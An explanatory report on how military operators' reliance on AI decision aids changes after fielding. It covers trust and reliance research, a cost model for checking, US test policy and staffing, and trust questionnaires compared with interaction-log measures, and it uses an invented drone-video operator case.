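# Measuring how military operators' reliance on AI changes after a system is fielded

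## What reliance on an automated aid is and why it changes with use

Reliance on an automated aid means accepting its output, not checking that output, or leaving part of a task to the aid. An aid is any automated or AI system that gives an operator a cue, a classification or a recommendation, or carries out part of the task. The US military has worked with such systems for decades, including autopilots, missile guidance and highly automated missile defenses (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, *Trusted Partners*, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, 2021). Newer aids use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, to search video or radar for objects of interest. Operators work with an aid for months after its *fielding*, or release to military units for real use, and their reliance on it can change considerably in that time.

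### One operator over ninety days

An invented case shows the change that worries evaluators. Sergeant Hale, on a 90-day deployment, reviews the output of an aid that scans drone video and marks vehicles as hostile. Each mark is a *cue*, which she can accept, check or reject. She sees twenty cues a day, and those she accepts go to the officers who decide on strikes. The aid is wrong about one cue in a thousand, but nobody has told her that.

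In her first week, Hale compares every cue with the raw video, the radio log and a map of friendly and civilian movements. This takes about three minutes a cue, or an hour a day, and every cue is correct. By day 30 she has seen 600 cues, no longer checks the radio log, and opens the map only when something looks odd. By day 60 she spends ten seconds on most cues. On day 71, after about 1,400 correct cues, the aid marks a relief agency's water tanker as a missile launcher. The map shows the agency's convoy route, but Hale accepts the cue without opening the map.

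The tanker cue was Hale's *first failure*, meaning the first consequential error an operator meets when using the aid. Accepting it was *overreliance*, because the cue was wrong and she could have found that out. If the convoy had been missing from every source available to her, the aid and the map would have been at fault, and her acceptance would be little evidence of how she works. The course of her checking from day 1 to day 90 is her *reliance trajectory*.

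### Attitude and behavior

Hale may have come to trust the aid too much, but trust differs from reliance, and a study that measures one has not measured the other. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the most widely used account, defines trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behavior. In Lee and See's account, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to action, but factors such as workload, self-confidence, lack of time, and the effort of using the automation can intervene along the way. Hale might therefore trust the aid completely and still open the map every time because her commander insists on it, or have serious doubts and accept a cue anyway because thirty more are waiting.

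Operators can rely on an automated aid too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper set much of the vocabulary, called overreliance *misuse* and the rejection of automation that works *disuse*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) applies the same distinction to single decisions: a user over-relies by accepting incorrect advice and under-relies by rejecting correct advice. An operator who accepts everything from a very accurate aid will nearly always be right, but she may still be unable to tell a good cue from a bad one.

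Lee and See propose matching trust to what the automation can do, which they call *calibration*. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They add two refinements that matter for an aid in the field. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. *Specificity* is how closely trust follows a particular function of the system, or its capability at a particular moment. If the aid does well on open roads by day and badly in towns at dusk, Hale's trust could be about right on average but too high in towns at dusk.

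According to Lee and See, trust changes with use because it builds on what the automation has done so far, what the operator understands of how it works, and what she knows of its purpose. The order in which these shape trust varies. In one study they review, factory operators began with trial and error, then came to understand the automation, and ended with something like faith in it. In another, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with faith and developed a sense of its predictability later. Konaev and colleagues also report that people often approach decision-support software with high expectations, then lower their opinion of it more than is warranted after an error. Hale's shift from caution to acceptance is therefore one of several possible patterns.

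Two more terms describe how reliance goes wrong. *Complacency* is checking an aid less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, typically after a long run of correct performance. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong cue, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid gave no cue. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment with 25 pilots that tested for both kinds of error. All the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire alert, although the other engine readings were normal, and they missed 55 percent of the faults that the automation failed to flag. The more experienced pilots were less likely to notice such failures. However, this finding compares different pilots and does not show how any one pilot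 changes with experience.

In their review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, chiefly when other tasks competed for the operator's attention. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

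### When less checking makes sense

Hale's checking fell by more than 90% in two months. Some of that fall may have been sensible. Checking takes time she could spend on other work, and if the aid is almost never wrong, most checks find no errors. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants described adjusting their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

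How far checking should fall is a question with a calculable answer, given some assumptions. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts for errors, and the same reasoning applies to cues. Let *q* be the aid's error rate and *V* the minutes spent checking a cue. If an error is present, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of still having missed it after *V* minutes is e^(−V/κ). Correcting an error once found takes *R* minutes. An error that slips through costs *c* minutes, a figure that stands for all the harm it does. The expected cost of a cue is then

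V + q · [R · (1 − e^(−V/κ)) + c · e^(−V/κ)]

The worker wants the *V* that makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

V = κ · ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

The quantity q† is the break-even error rate for the aid, below which it is best not to check at all. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours, so the break-even rate is about 0.85 percent.

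Suppose that Hale needs one minute on average to find an error, and that harm is measured in minutes of lost work. With an aid that is wrong once in a thousand cues, checking is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 1,000 minutes (about seventeen hours) more harm than a caught one. If her cues only fed a count of road traffic, a wrong one would do far less harm than that, and she would be right to accept them unchecked. But her cues can lead to strikes. Minutes are a crude measure of the harm from a strike on a relief convoy. Even at 100,000 minutes, which is roughly one person's working year and surely too low, checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above one in 100,000, and the best checking time for her aid would be 4.6 minutes a cue. She spent less than that in her first week, and the ten seconds she spent on day 71 were so far below it that they show complacency.

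The formula also implies that good performance should reduce checking only slowly. If the aid erred ten times less often, Hale would be justified in cutting her check from 4.6 minutes to 2.3. Her rate of accepted errors would stay at one in 100,000, because a well-calibrated operator uses a better aid to save time until the aid is good enough to need no checking. Overestimating the aid's reliability does more harm than underestimating it by the same factor. If Hale believed the aid ten times more reliable than it is, she would save 2.3 minutes a cue but accept ten times as many errors, for a net loss of 6.7 minutes a cue once the harm from those errors is converted to minutes. If she believed it ten times less reliable than it is, the net loss would be 1.4 minutes a cue.

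Hale has to infer the error rate from experience, and her long run of correct cues misleads her. After *k* checked cues without an error, she can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/*k*. If she had checked all 1,400 of her cues, she could claim a rate below roughly one in 500. To show that the aid errs less than once in 100,000 cues, she would need about 300,000 checks without an error, and she receives only 1,800 cues in a whole deployment. Her actual evidence is weaker still, because only checked cues count. Once she stops opening the map, she cannot tell a wrong cue that she accepts from a correct one.

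Lijo's model provides a standard for judging behavior but no data on how people behave, since its one experiment used an AI system as the reviewer. When told that errors in the drafts were one-tenth as common as they really were, the system checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets a different standard. It calculates the best way for people in a flight simulation to divide their attention among several tasks, one of them automated, and finds that this is the same however reliable the automation is. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than this ideal but improved over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. An evaluator who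 sees checking fall therefore cannot call it complacency without first establishing the error rate, the stakes and how much checking they warrant.

### From test to fielding

In the United States, a major military system goes through two kinds of test before units receive it in quantity. Developmental testing comes first, and engineers largely run it. It stresses the system to confirm that it functions in its intended missions and establishes whether it is ready for operational testing, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. For operational testing, the Pentagon's test instruction calls for typical users or units to operate the system under conditions that simulate combat stress. The Defense Acquisition University reproduces the instruction in its online guide, *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. Meanwhile, the manufacturer builds a small first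 batch. A system that passes the operational test generally moves on to full-rate production and fielding, according to the National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006). Further operational tests may follow to refine earlier estimates or to re-examine the system in a new environment or against a new threat, according to AcqNotes, an unofficial reference site.

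DAU lists personnel training and the initial operational test in the same phase of a program, so the crews in that test are likely to be new to the system. Suppose twelve operators each use Hale's aid for five days, at twenty cues a day. Together they review 1,200 cues, of which one or two are likely to be wrong, and each operator has about a 10 percent chance of seeing a wrong cue. The testers can plant more errors to measure how often operators catch them, but every operator will have less than a week's experience and will still be checking cues as Hale did in her first week. Testing a hundred crews for five days would give a very precise estimate of reliance in week one, but it would not measure reliance in month three.

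New crews can also rely too heavily on automation. In April 2003, a US Patriot missile-defense battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. Investigators laid part of the blame on operators' uncritical trust in automation, and Konaev and colleagues note that training and exercises had reinforced that trust. A short test could in principle expose overreliance that crews bring from training, but not overreliance that develops in the unit.

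Academic research has a similar gap. Studies typically measure reliance immediately after people first use a system (*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, 2026), though some researchers have begun to follow it over repeated use. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Military rules do require testing after initial fielding, but the triggers that DAU quotes are upgrades and other changes to the system. Hale's aid has not changed between day 1 and day 71, so those triggers would not apply.

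Evaluators have to follow operators after fielding to learn what happens in month three, and that raises three questions. The first is what to measure: Hale's stated trust, the seconds she spends on each cue, or the share of wrong cues she accepts. The second is how many operators a study needs and how long it should follow them, since each operator experiences a first failure only once and some will finish a deployment without experiencing any. The third is whether evaluators may stage errors in real operations, where a false cue that an operator accepts could reach the officers who order strikes.

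## What military test policy asks for after a system is fielded

US military policy requires some testing of AI systems after fielding. The main rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and binds the military services and every other part of the department. The Pentagon's AI office, its developmental testers and the National Academies also offer advice, which programs don't have to follow. The binding duties after fielding mostly concern the AI model and its operating conditions. The plainest official warning that operators like Sergeant Hale may change appears in the optional advice.

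### The binding manual

The manual requires operational testing to continue into "operations and sustainment," the years in which units use and maintain a system. The program manager, who runs the system's acquisition, must plan for the period after deployment and set the criteria that will trigger new tests and performance reports. The program's test strategy must include a system monitoring plan. Test organizations must document unexpected outcomes in the field and support safeguards such as automated alerts and a way to return to an earlier version of the software. They must also make it possible to promptly detect *data drift*, a change in a model's inputs, such as when a model trained on summer video starts to receive video of snow.

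The manual also requires test agencies to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, whether their instructions are adequate, and whether they can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. Hale needed that last ability on day 71. The list also includes "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system," which is less useful because an operator who trusts an aid far too much would easily pass. Lee and See's calibration would be a better standard.

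The manual sets no schedule for repeating these evaluations of users, and its triggers for new testing concern the system and its environment rather than the users. The monitoring plan is meant to detect "changes to design or environment." Program staff must list the measures that testers will re-evaluate in service because of new sensors, new data feeds and a changing threat. The manual also provides for evaluating changes in a system's effectiveness after fielding, and the two causes it names are deliberate model updates and model drift.

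None of these triggers would have caught Hale's decline in checking, since neither the aid nor its surroundings changed. A drift detector would have compared the incoming video with the training video and found nothing unusual. Monitoring could even mislead if the program counted every accepted cue as correct, because the aid's apparent accuracy would rise as Hale stopped checking.

A determined program manager could still track reliance under the manual. It covers "any changes" to operational effectiveness and gives model updates and drift only as examples. Effectiveness depends partly on whether users notice unexpected behavior, so a decline in how well they notice it arguably counts as a change. The program manager also writes the trigger criteria, which could include a drop in the time operators spend checking the AI's output. But a program manager who never measured operators again after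 the initial operational test could plausibly claim to have complied.

The manual also does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The department intends to add them when test procedures mature. Hale's aid would fall under the manual, whose main focus is supervised learning, or learning from labeled examples. A chat assistant that summarized the same video for her would not, although she could come to rely on it in much the same way. The military already uses a wide range of AI systems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined cases that included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that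 October.

### What the advice adds

In May 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced four frameworks for testing AI. They cover the model, human systems integration (how well a system and its users work together), integration with other systems, and operational testing. The office put drift monitoring in the model framework, but in its guidance on human systems integration it also warns that the quality of human use may drift, and it calls for evaluation after deployment. That warning applies to Hale's case. The guidance is official, because the manual makes the office responsible for issuing advice on testing, but it is not binding.

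Two guidebooks from the Pentagon's developmental testers followed in 2025. The first, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), recommends replacing separate test events with a continuum of testing throughout a system's life, including "continuous validation" of fielded systems that learn. It names calibrated trust and human-machine teaming as critical areas for testing, in order to avoid costly rework and keep the design in line with operational needs. Those reasons suggest testing while engineers can still change the design. Like the manual, the guidebook leaves generative AI for later.

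The second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), would not help Hale's evaluators much. It covers testing after the military has accepted a system, but only for machines that act physically in the world, and it excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act," such as Hale's. It also describes the department's models and measures of how people team with autonomous systems as "not yet comprehensive or mature." Even a program that wanted to track its operators would therefore have no standard measures to adopt, and would have to choose among questionnaires, logs and tests of its own.

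Outside experts have noted the same imbalance. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the Department of the Air Force, recommends more emphasis on human-systems integration. Yet the National Academies define the monitoring phase of an AI system's life by the model's performance and retraining. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that military testing has concentrated on the technology's performance and reliability and neglected its integration with operators, which may itself affect performance.

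The REAIM 2024 Blueprint for Action, a non-binding international statement on military AI, sets out the broad principle that humans must remain responsible and accountable for how militaries use AI. In *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) consider what this would require of testers. They argue that human users should take part in testing throughout a system's life, and that traditional human-factors methods need adapting because deployed AI requires ongoing monitoring.

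### A staged evaluation, step by step

These documents describe parts of a *staged evaluation*, in which testing continues through limited and then full fielding, and results at set points can change how units use the system. The four stages below combine those parts for an aid like Hale's. The numbers are hypothetical, and most of the material about the operator is inference.

The evaluation begins in a simulator, before any unit receives the aid. Twelve operators each review 40 recorded cues, four of them wrong, with the same map and radio log that they will have in the field. Testers record which cues the operators accept and how long they spend on each. If the operators accept five of the 48 wrong cues, for example, testers can compare later results with that number to see whether operators are getting better or worse. The Department of Defense manual supports much of this stage. It requires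 test strategies to include simulation, both for human-machine teaming and for rare or dangerous conditions, and it requires testers to hold back test data that the developers have never seen. The use of the simulator results as a baseline for later measurements of operators is this report's inference from the manual.

One unit then uses the aid in real operations for 90 days. The software logs each cue, which sources the operator opened, how many seconds she spent and what she decided. Twelve operators at twenty cues a day produce 21,600 cues, of which about 22 are wrong. Analysts can find most of those by rechecking every cue afterward. At three minutes a cue, Hale's pace in her first week, this takes 1,080 hours, about two-thirds of one person's working year. The manual requires unexpected outcomes to be documented, which supports keeping a record of the aid's errors. The AI office calls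 for evaluation after deployment, which supports recording what operators do. The need for a full log and a complete recheck is inferred from this guidance.

Rechecking every cue becomes impractical once the aid spreads to more units. Five hundred operators would produce 900,000 cues in 90 days, and 27 people would need a year to recheck them. Evaluators would therefore use *periodic probes*, which are short measurements repeated on a schedule. Each new unit takes the simulator test before it starts using the aid and again on days 30, 60 and 90, with different wrong cues each time. Evaluators also keep the log running, because operators know the simulator is a test and may check more carefully there than at work. An operator who catches every wrong cue in the simulator but spends ten seconds a cue on duty can find errors but has largely stopped looking for them. The principle of repeated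 evaluation comes from the AI office and from Helmer and colleagues, while the simulator probes and their timing are inferred.

The last part of the plan is a set of thresholds, which evaluators fix before fielding begins so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. Suppose a unit of twelve operators may accept no more than 12 wrong cues out of 48. If it accepts five at the start but 15 on day 60, it retrains and takes another probe. If it fails again, it may keep using the aid to count road traffic but not to support strikes, or the software may hold back each cue until the operator has opened the map. Evaluators would have to determine whether twelve operators are enough to distinguish a real decline from chance before choosing the limit.

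The manual offers a precedent for such thresholds in its trigger criteria and its "safer modes" for a system that performs badly, though applying these to operators is an inference. The restriction matters because retraining may not work, as Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests. After a major update, the aid would return to the simulator, because operators' experience with the old version might mislead them about the new one. The manual's triggers already cover new testing after an update.

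### Staffing and policy in late 2026

The copy of the manual on the department's directives website carries its original date, December 9, 2024, and lists no amendments. The office that issued it, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has since lost much of its staff. It is the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts in a May 2025 memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), on the ground that redundant and nonessential functions were impeding the rapid deployment of the best systems. The order limited the office, which had 94 staff, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth put the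 savings at $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). Part of that drop came from programs that had finished testing, merged or ended, and from others that the office decided no longer needed oversight. GAO concluded that the strain on staff makes weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, although Scanlon notes that GAO confirmed no actual case. Staffing has partly recovered since the cuts.

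A program that leaves the oversight list must still follow the manual, but it no longer needs the test office to approve its test plans. Its own managers largely decide whether to monitor operators. Programs on the Pentagon's rapid acquisition pathway, which bypasses some of the usual steps, get especially little outside review. The test office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, but by February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110, Scanlon reports.

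In its letter to Congress, GAO asked whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee such programs, and whether the Pentagon needs its own repository for digital test data, which a contractor now manages. Interaction logs covering months of use would need a permanent repository of that kind, ideally one where evaluators could compare units and successive versions of an aid.

The Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons test reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), so outsiders will find it harder to learn what programs do. Those reports would have been a natural place to look for evidence that a program was monitoring its operators after fielding.

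The Pentagon's AI policy has also shifted toward speed. A January 2026 strategy, *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*, seeks to prioritize rapid AI development across the department, according to GAO. The department's AI office, which used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, now sits under the research and engineering chief. Some analysts warned that this change could sideline the office. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, one of the office's senior officials, says the change has allowed it to move much faster.

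As of February 2026, the office that oversees responsible AI, the Pentagon's program for keeping its AI safe and lawful, had filled three of its ten authorized posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In October, GAO recommended that the AI office address these workforce needs and define who is responsible for what in the forum where officials discuss such issues. The AI office's advice on human use remains available to programs, but these vacancies leave few people whose job is to promote it.

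### Fielding fast or testing first

Supporters of rapid fielding see delay as dangerous. Rivals are investing heavily in military AI, and a unit waiting for an aid has to work without it. The CDAO describes its approach as "taking calculated risks" to deliver technology in successive versions, with improvements in each.

This argument is somewhat stronger for tests of reliance. A three-month test before fielding could reveal slow changes in operators' behavior, but it would delay fielding to every unit by three months, and the developer might release a new version before the test ended. Three months of real use would provide better evidence because operators would face real stakes and the aid's real error rate.

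Learning in use works only if mistakes are discovered, however, and overreliance tends to hide them. Users notice a crash and report it, but an operator who accepts a wrong cue usually doesn't notice the error, so the developer hears that the aid is working well. Without an independent check, a unit in Hale's position might send back favorable reviews for 70 days.

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, argues against rushing systems into the field. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he warns that competition with China could lead the Pentagon to skimp on testing. Troops would then discover in battle that their systems do not work as intended, while the enemy was trying to counter them.

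GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programs entered the rapid pathway with technology that still needed development, which delayed weapons that were meant to arrive sooner. This weakens the assumption that less preparation means earlier delivery. However, the finding concerns immature hardware and software, and it does not show that tests of operators would save time.

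For reliance, the case for preparation is strongest for two steps that take fairly little effort, the simulator baseline and the interaction log. In the example above, each operator would need at most two hours to review the 40 baseline cues. The log requires engineering work, but a program that adds it six months after fielding will have no record of how carefully its first operators checked the aid's output in week one. A program can take both steps and still field an aid quickly to one unit. Expanding to hundreds of operators before that unit has completed a deployment is harder to defend, because the program would expose many more people to a problem it has not yet had time to observe.

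## Trust questionnaires compared with behaviour in interaction logs

Evaluators who want to track Sergeant Hale's reliance on the aid after fielding can ask her how much she trusts it or record what she does with each cue. Asking is quick, and Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, count more than 60 trust questionnaires for automation, robots and computers. Recording requires an *interaction log*, a time-stamped record of the aid's outputs and the operator's actions. The two methods can give quite different results for the same operator.

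### What the questionnaires ask

The most widely used trust scale comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). According to Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Jian and colleagues gathered words that people use to describe trust and distrust, then asked participants to rate how closely each word related to trust and to distrust. Words that rated high for trust rated low for distrust, so Jian and colleagues treated the two as opposite ends of one dimension.

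The finished scale has twelve statements, which the respondent rates from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive," and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system." The evaluator reverses the distrust ratings, so that a 2 counts as a 6, and combines all twelve into one score.

Jian and colleagues did not check whether scores track related measures and differ from unrelated ones, the usual way psychologists establish that a scale measures what it is meant to measure. Wright and colleagues later tried to fill this gap by analyzing 503 completed questionnaires from six US Army studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets. The answers fell into two related but distinct groups, one for trust and one for distrust. In one of the studies, participants who thought the agent more reliable gave higher trust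 ratings in all four trials, but their distrust ratings clearly followed perceived reliability in only one. Wright and colleagues therefore advise scoring the two groups separately. If Hale became both more confident in her aid and more suspicious of it, a combined score might hardly change.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath et al., 2025) tested the scale on newer systems. About 540 people read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. In the first of two studies, those who read about a system that performed well scored 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher than those who read about one that performed badly. Trust scores also predicted how willing people said they were to use the system. However, the participants did not use the systems during the research, and McGrath and colleagues call for tests against actual behaviour.

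A short version of the scale has only three statements, which cover the respondent's confidence in the system, its reliability and whether she can trust it. It performed about as well as the full scale, and an operator could complete it in seconds at the end of a shift. However, asking her repeatedly may affect her answers.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, developed its own trust scale, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), for defense testing. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) lists its nine statements. Four concern the operator's understanding of the system, such as "I understand the system's limitations." The other five concern performance and include "The system performs consistently" and "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds." Early studies showed that TOAST could detect differences in trust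 among operators with military ties.

TOAST's separate understanding score is useful for an aid like Hale's. An operator who gives the aid's performance the highest rating but says she does not know its limitations needs training, whatever her total score. But the understanding score measures only what she thinks she understands. On day 71, after 1,400 correct cues, Hale could sincerely claim to know the aid's limitations without knowing its error rate.

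A program that adapts either scale to its own aid should reword it carefully. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers Jian's scale, warns that researchers can easily invalidate a tested questionnaire by altering its parts. A program that rewords the statements halfway through a deployment also couldn't tell whether a change in scores came from the operators or the new wording.

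A trust score alone does not show whether an operator's trust is well calibrated. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, suggests also asking whether the user's trust changes with evidence about the system's performance and whether their actions match the risk of the task. Answering the second question requires a record of what the user did.

### What the agreement rate leaves out

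Suppose an aid gives an operator 1,000 cues, of which 950 are right, and she agrees with 970. Her *agreement rate*, the share of cues on which her decision matches the aid's, is 97 percent. This is the easiest measure to take from a log because the software already records both decisions.

An acceptance rate of 97 percent looks reasonable for an aid that is right 95 percent of the time, but operators who rely on the aid very differently can have the same rate. The operator may have accepted all 950 correct cues and 20 of the 50 wrong ones, or 930 correct cues and 40 wrong ones. If every decision is yes or no, so that rejecting a wrong cue gives the right answer, the two cases compare as follows.

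| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cues accepted, of 950 | 950 | 930 |
| Wrong cues accepted, of 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Agreement rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong-cue acceptance rate | 40% | 80% |
| Correct cues overridden | 0% | 2.1% |
| Right decisions, of 1,000 | 980 | 940 |

The aid alone would have made 950 right decisions. Operator A improves on that result, while Operator B does worse than the aid because she accepts most of its errors and adds 20 of her own. A commander who saw only the agreement rate could not tell the two operators apart.

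The table uses two more measures. The *wrong-cue acceptance rate* is the number of wrong cues the operator accepts divided by the number of wrong cues she receives. It comes closest to measuring overreliance, provided that she had the means to discover the errors. The *correct-cue override rate* is the number of correct cues she rejects divided by the number of correct cues she receives, and it measures the opposite fault. If *q* is the aid's error rate, *w* the wrong-cue acceptance rate and *o* the override rate, then

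agreement rate = (1 − q) · (1 − o) + q · w

An evaluator who knows only the agreement rate and the aid's error rate can't calculate *w*, the rate at which operators accept wrong cues, without also knowing how often they override correct ones. In the example, *w* could be anything from 40 to 100 percent. If the aid errs on 5 percent of cues, each additional percentage point of correct cues that operators override raises the implied value of *w* by 19 percentage points.

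The problem is worse for more accurate aids. Hale's aid is wrong once in a thousand cues, so an operator who caught all its errors and one who accepted them all would differ in agreement by only a tenth of a percentage point, if they treated correct cues alike. Changes in the agreement rate over time are just as hard to interpret. A rise from 97 to 98 percent could mean that the operator is overriding fewer correct cues, that she is catching fewer wrong ones, or that the aid has improved.

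Raees and Papangelis likewise conclude from their review of laboratory experiments that neither how often people agree with an AI system nor how often they switch to its answer shows whether their reliance was appropriate. An operator may also agree with a cue about a vehicle without relying on the system, because she had already recognized the vehicle herself.

Most of the experiments they reviewed deal with this by asking people to decide first, then showing them the AI's advice and letting them revise. This yields two more precise measures. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct AI advice in which the person changed to the right answer. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong AI advice in which the person kept her answer. A unit could ask for a first decision on a small random sample of cues, but could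 hardly do so on every cue, since the operator would then do all the work the aid was supposed to save.

### Measures of checking

Three other log measures describe how the operator works, and none of them requires the evaluator to know whether a cue was right.

*Time to accept* is the time between a cue appearing and the operator accepting it. Hale's fell from about three minutes to ten seconds. A weekly median is better than an average, which one long interruption can distort. But a falling median may only mean that she has learned to read the map faster. Evaluators can allow for this by timing skilled operators in a simulator. If nobody can open the map and find the vehicle in under thirty seconds, an operator who accepts a cue after ten seconds has not consulted the map for it.

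The *source-opening rate* is the share of cues for which the operator opens the underlying data, such as the raw video or the map, before deciding. It would have been the clearest warning about Hale, who by day 30 was opening the map only for odd-looking cues. The log has to record the order of events, since opening the map after accepting a cue can't inform the decision to accept it. It also has to record enough detail. If Hale left the map open on a second screen all day, a crude log would show one opening but not where she looked.

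The *manual takeover rate* suits aids that carry out part of a task, such as an autopilot. It measures how many times per hour of use the operator switches the automation off or takes control. A falling rate may be a good sign if the automation has improved or if the early takeovers were unnecessary. To interpret a fall, evaluators need to classify a sample of takeovers by whether the automation was about to fail, which again requires knowing whether the operator or the automation was right.

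### Acting on an alarm and relaxing without one

Measures based on cues don't capture what happens when the aid gives no cue. Hale's aid can mark a harmless tanker as a launcher, which is a false alarm, or pass over a real launcher, which is a miss. Acting on an alarm, which researchers often call *compliance*, is a different behavior from relaxing when there is no alarm, and an operator can be careful about only one of them.

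Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass under the drone and 100 of them are launchers. The aid marks 90 of the launchers and ten other vehicles. The operator checks all 100 marks and rejects the ten false ones, so her wrong-cue acceptance rate is zero. But she never looks at the 9,900 unmarked vehicles, so she misses the ten launchers among them. A log of her cues would show no errors because it would not include those ten launchers.

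To measure how an operator searches footage the aid hasn't marked, the software has to record how much of that footage she views and how many of the aid's misses she finds. Evaluators should report these figures separately from her response to alarms, because an operator who checks marks well but never searches the rest could still get a middling score on a single measure of reliance. The two behaviors may also change for different reasons, since frequent false alarms give an operator reason to doubt the next alarm, and finding a miss gives her reason to keep searching.

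### Why the right answer arrives late or never

The wrong-cue acceptance rate and the override rate depend on *ground truth*, an independent finding of what the vehicle was. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the answer to every item beforehand. Hale's unit may wait weeks for an answer, and for many cues it will never get one.

Checking whether a cue was correct is difficult partly because the operator's decision affects what anyone can learn. If Hale rejects a correct cue, nobody follows the launcher and it drives away, so nothing shows that she was wrong. If she accepts a cue and a strike follows, the blast may destroy the evidence, and her unit may have nobody on the ground to inspect the wreckage. Overhead images can confirm that a vehicle burned without showing what it carried. An enemy also has reasons to hide losses and plant decoys. If another agency learns the truth, the answer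 may be classified too highly to enter the aid's log. Cues about intent are even harder to check. If an aid predicts that a vehicle is about to attack and a strike destroys it, nobody can observe what the vehicle would have done.

Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, a US Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators in both cases had the ability and the time to examine the tracks and conclude that they were not missiles, but failed to do so. The evidence of overreliance is strong because the aircraft were friendly, so their own forces noticed the losses at once, knew what had been hit and investigated. A mistaken strike on a stranger's truck might not be investigated. Close calls are also easy to discount. Razin and Alexander cite reports of repeated close calls between Patriots and friendly aircraft in the 1991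 Gulf War, after which the Army and its main contractor praised the system's success.

Analysts can recover some of the missing answers by rechecking old cues. Rechecking measures overreliance better than it measures the aid's overall accuracy, because a recheck with the operator's own sources finds exactly the errors she could have found. The analysts should not see the aid's answer first, or they may accept its mistakes as the operator did.

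The main obstacle is the work needed to recheck every cue. Checking a random sample takes less work but finds few errors when errors are rare. A 5 percent sample of the 21,600 cues that twelve operators receive in 90 days would contain 1,080 cues, probably including about one wrong one. Evaluators could instead plant cues they know to be wrong, but doing so in live operations raises safety problems.

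### How well stated trust predicts use

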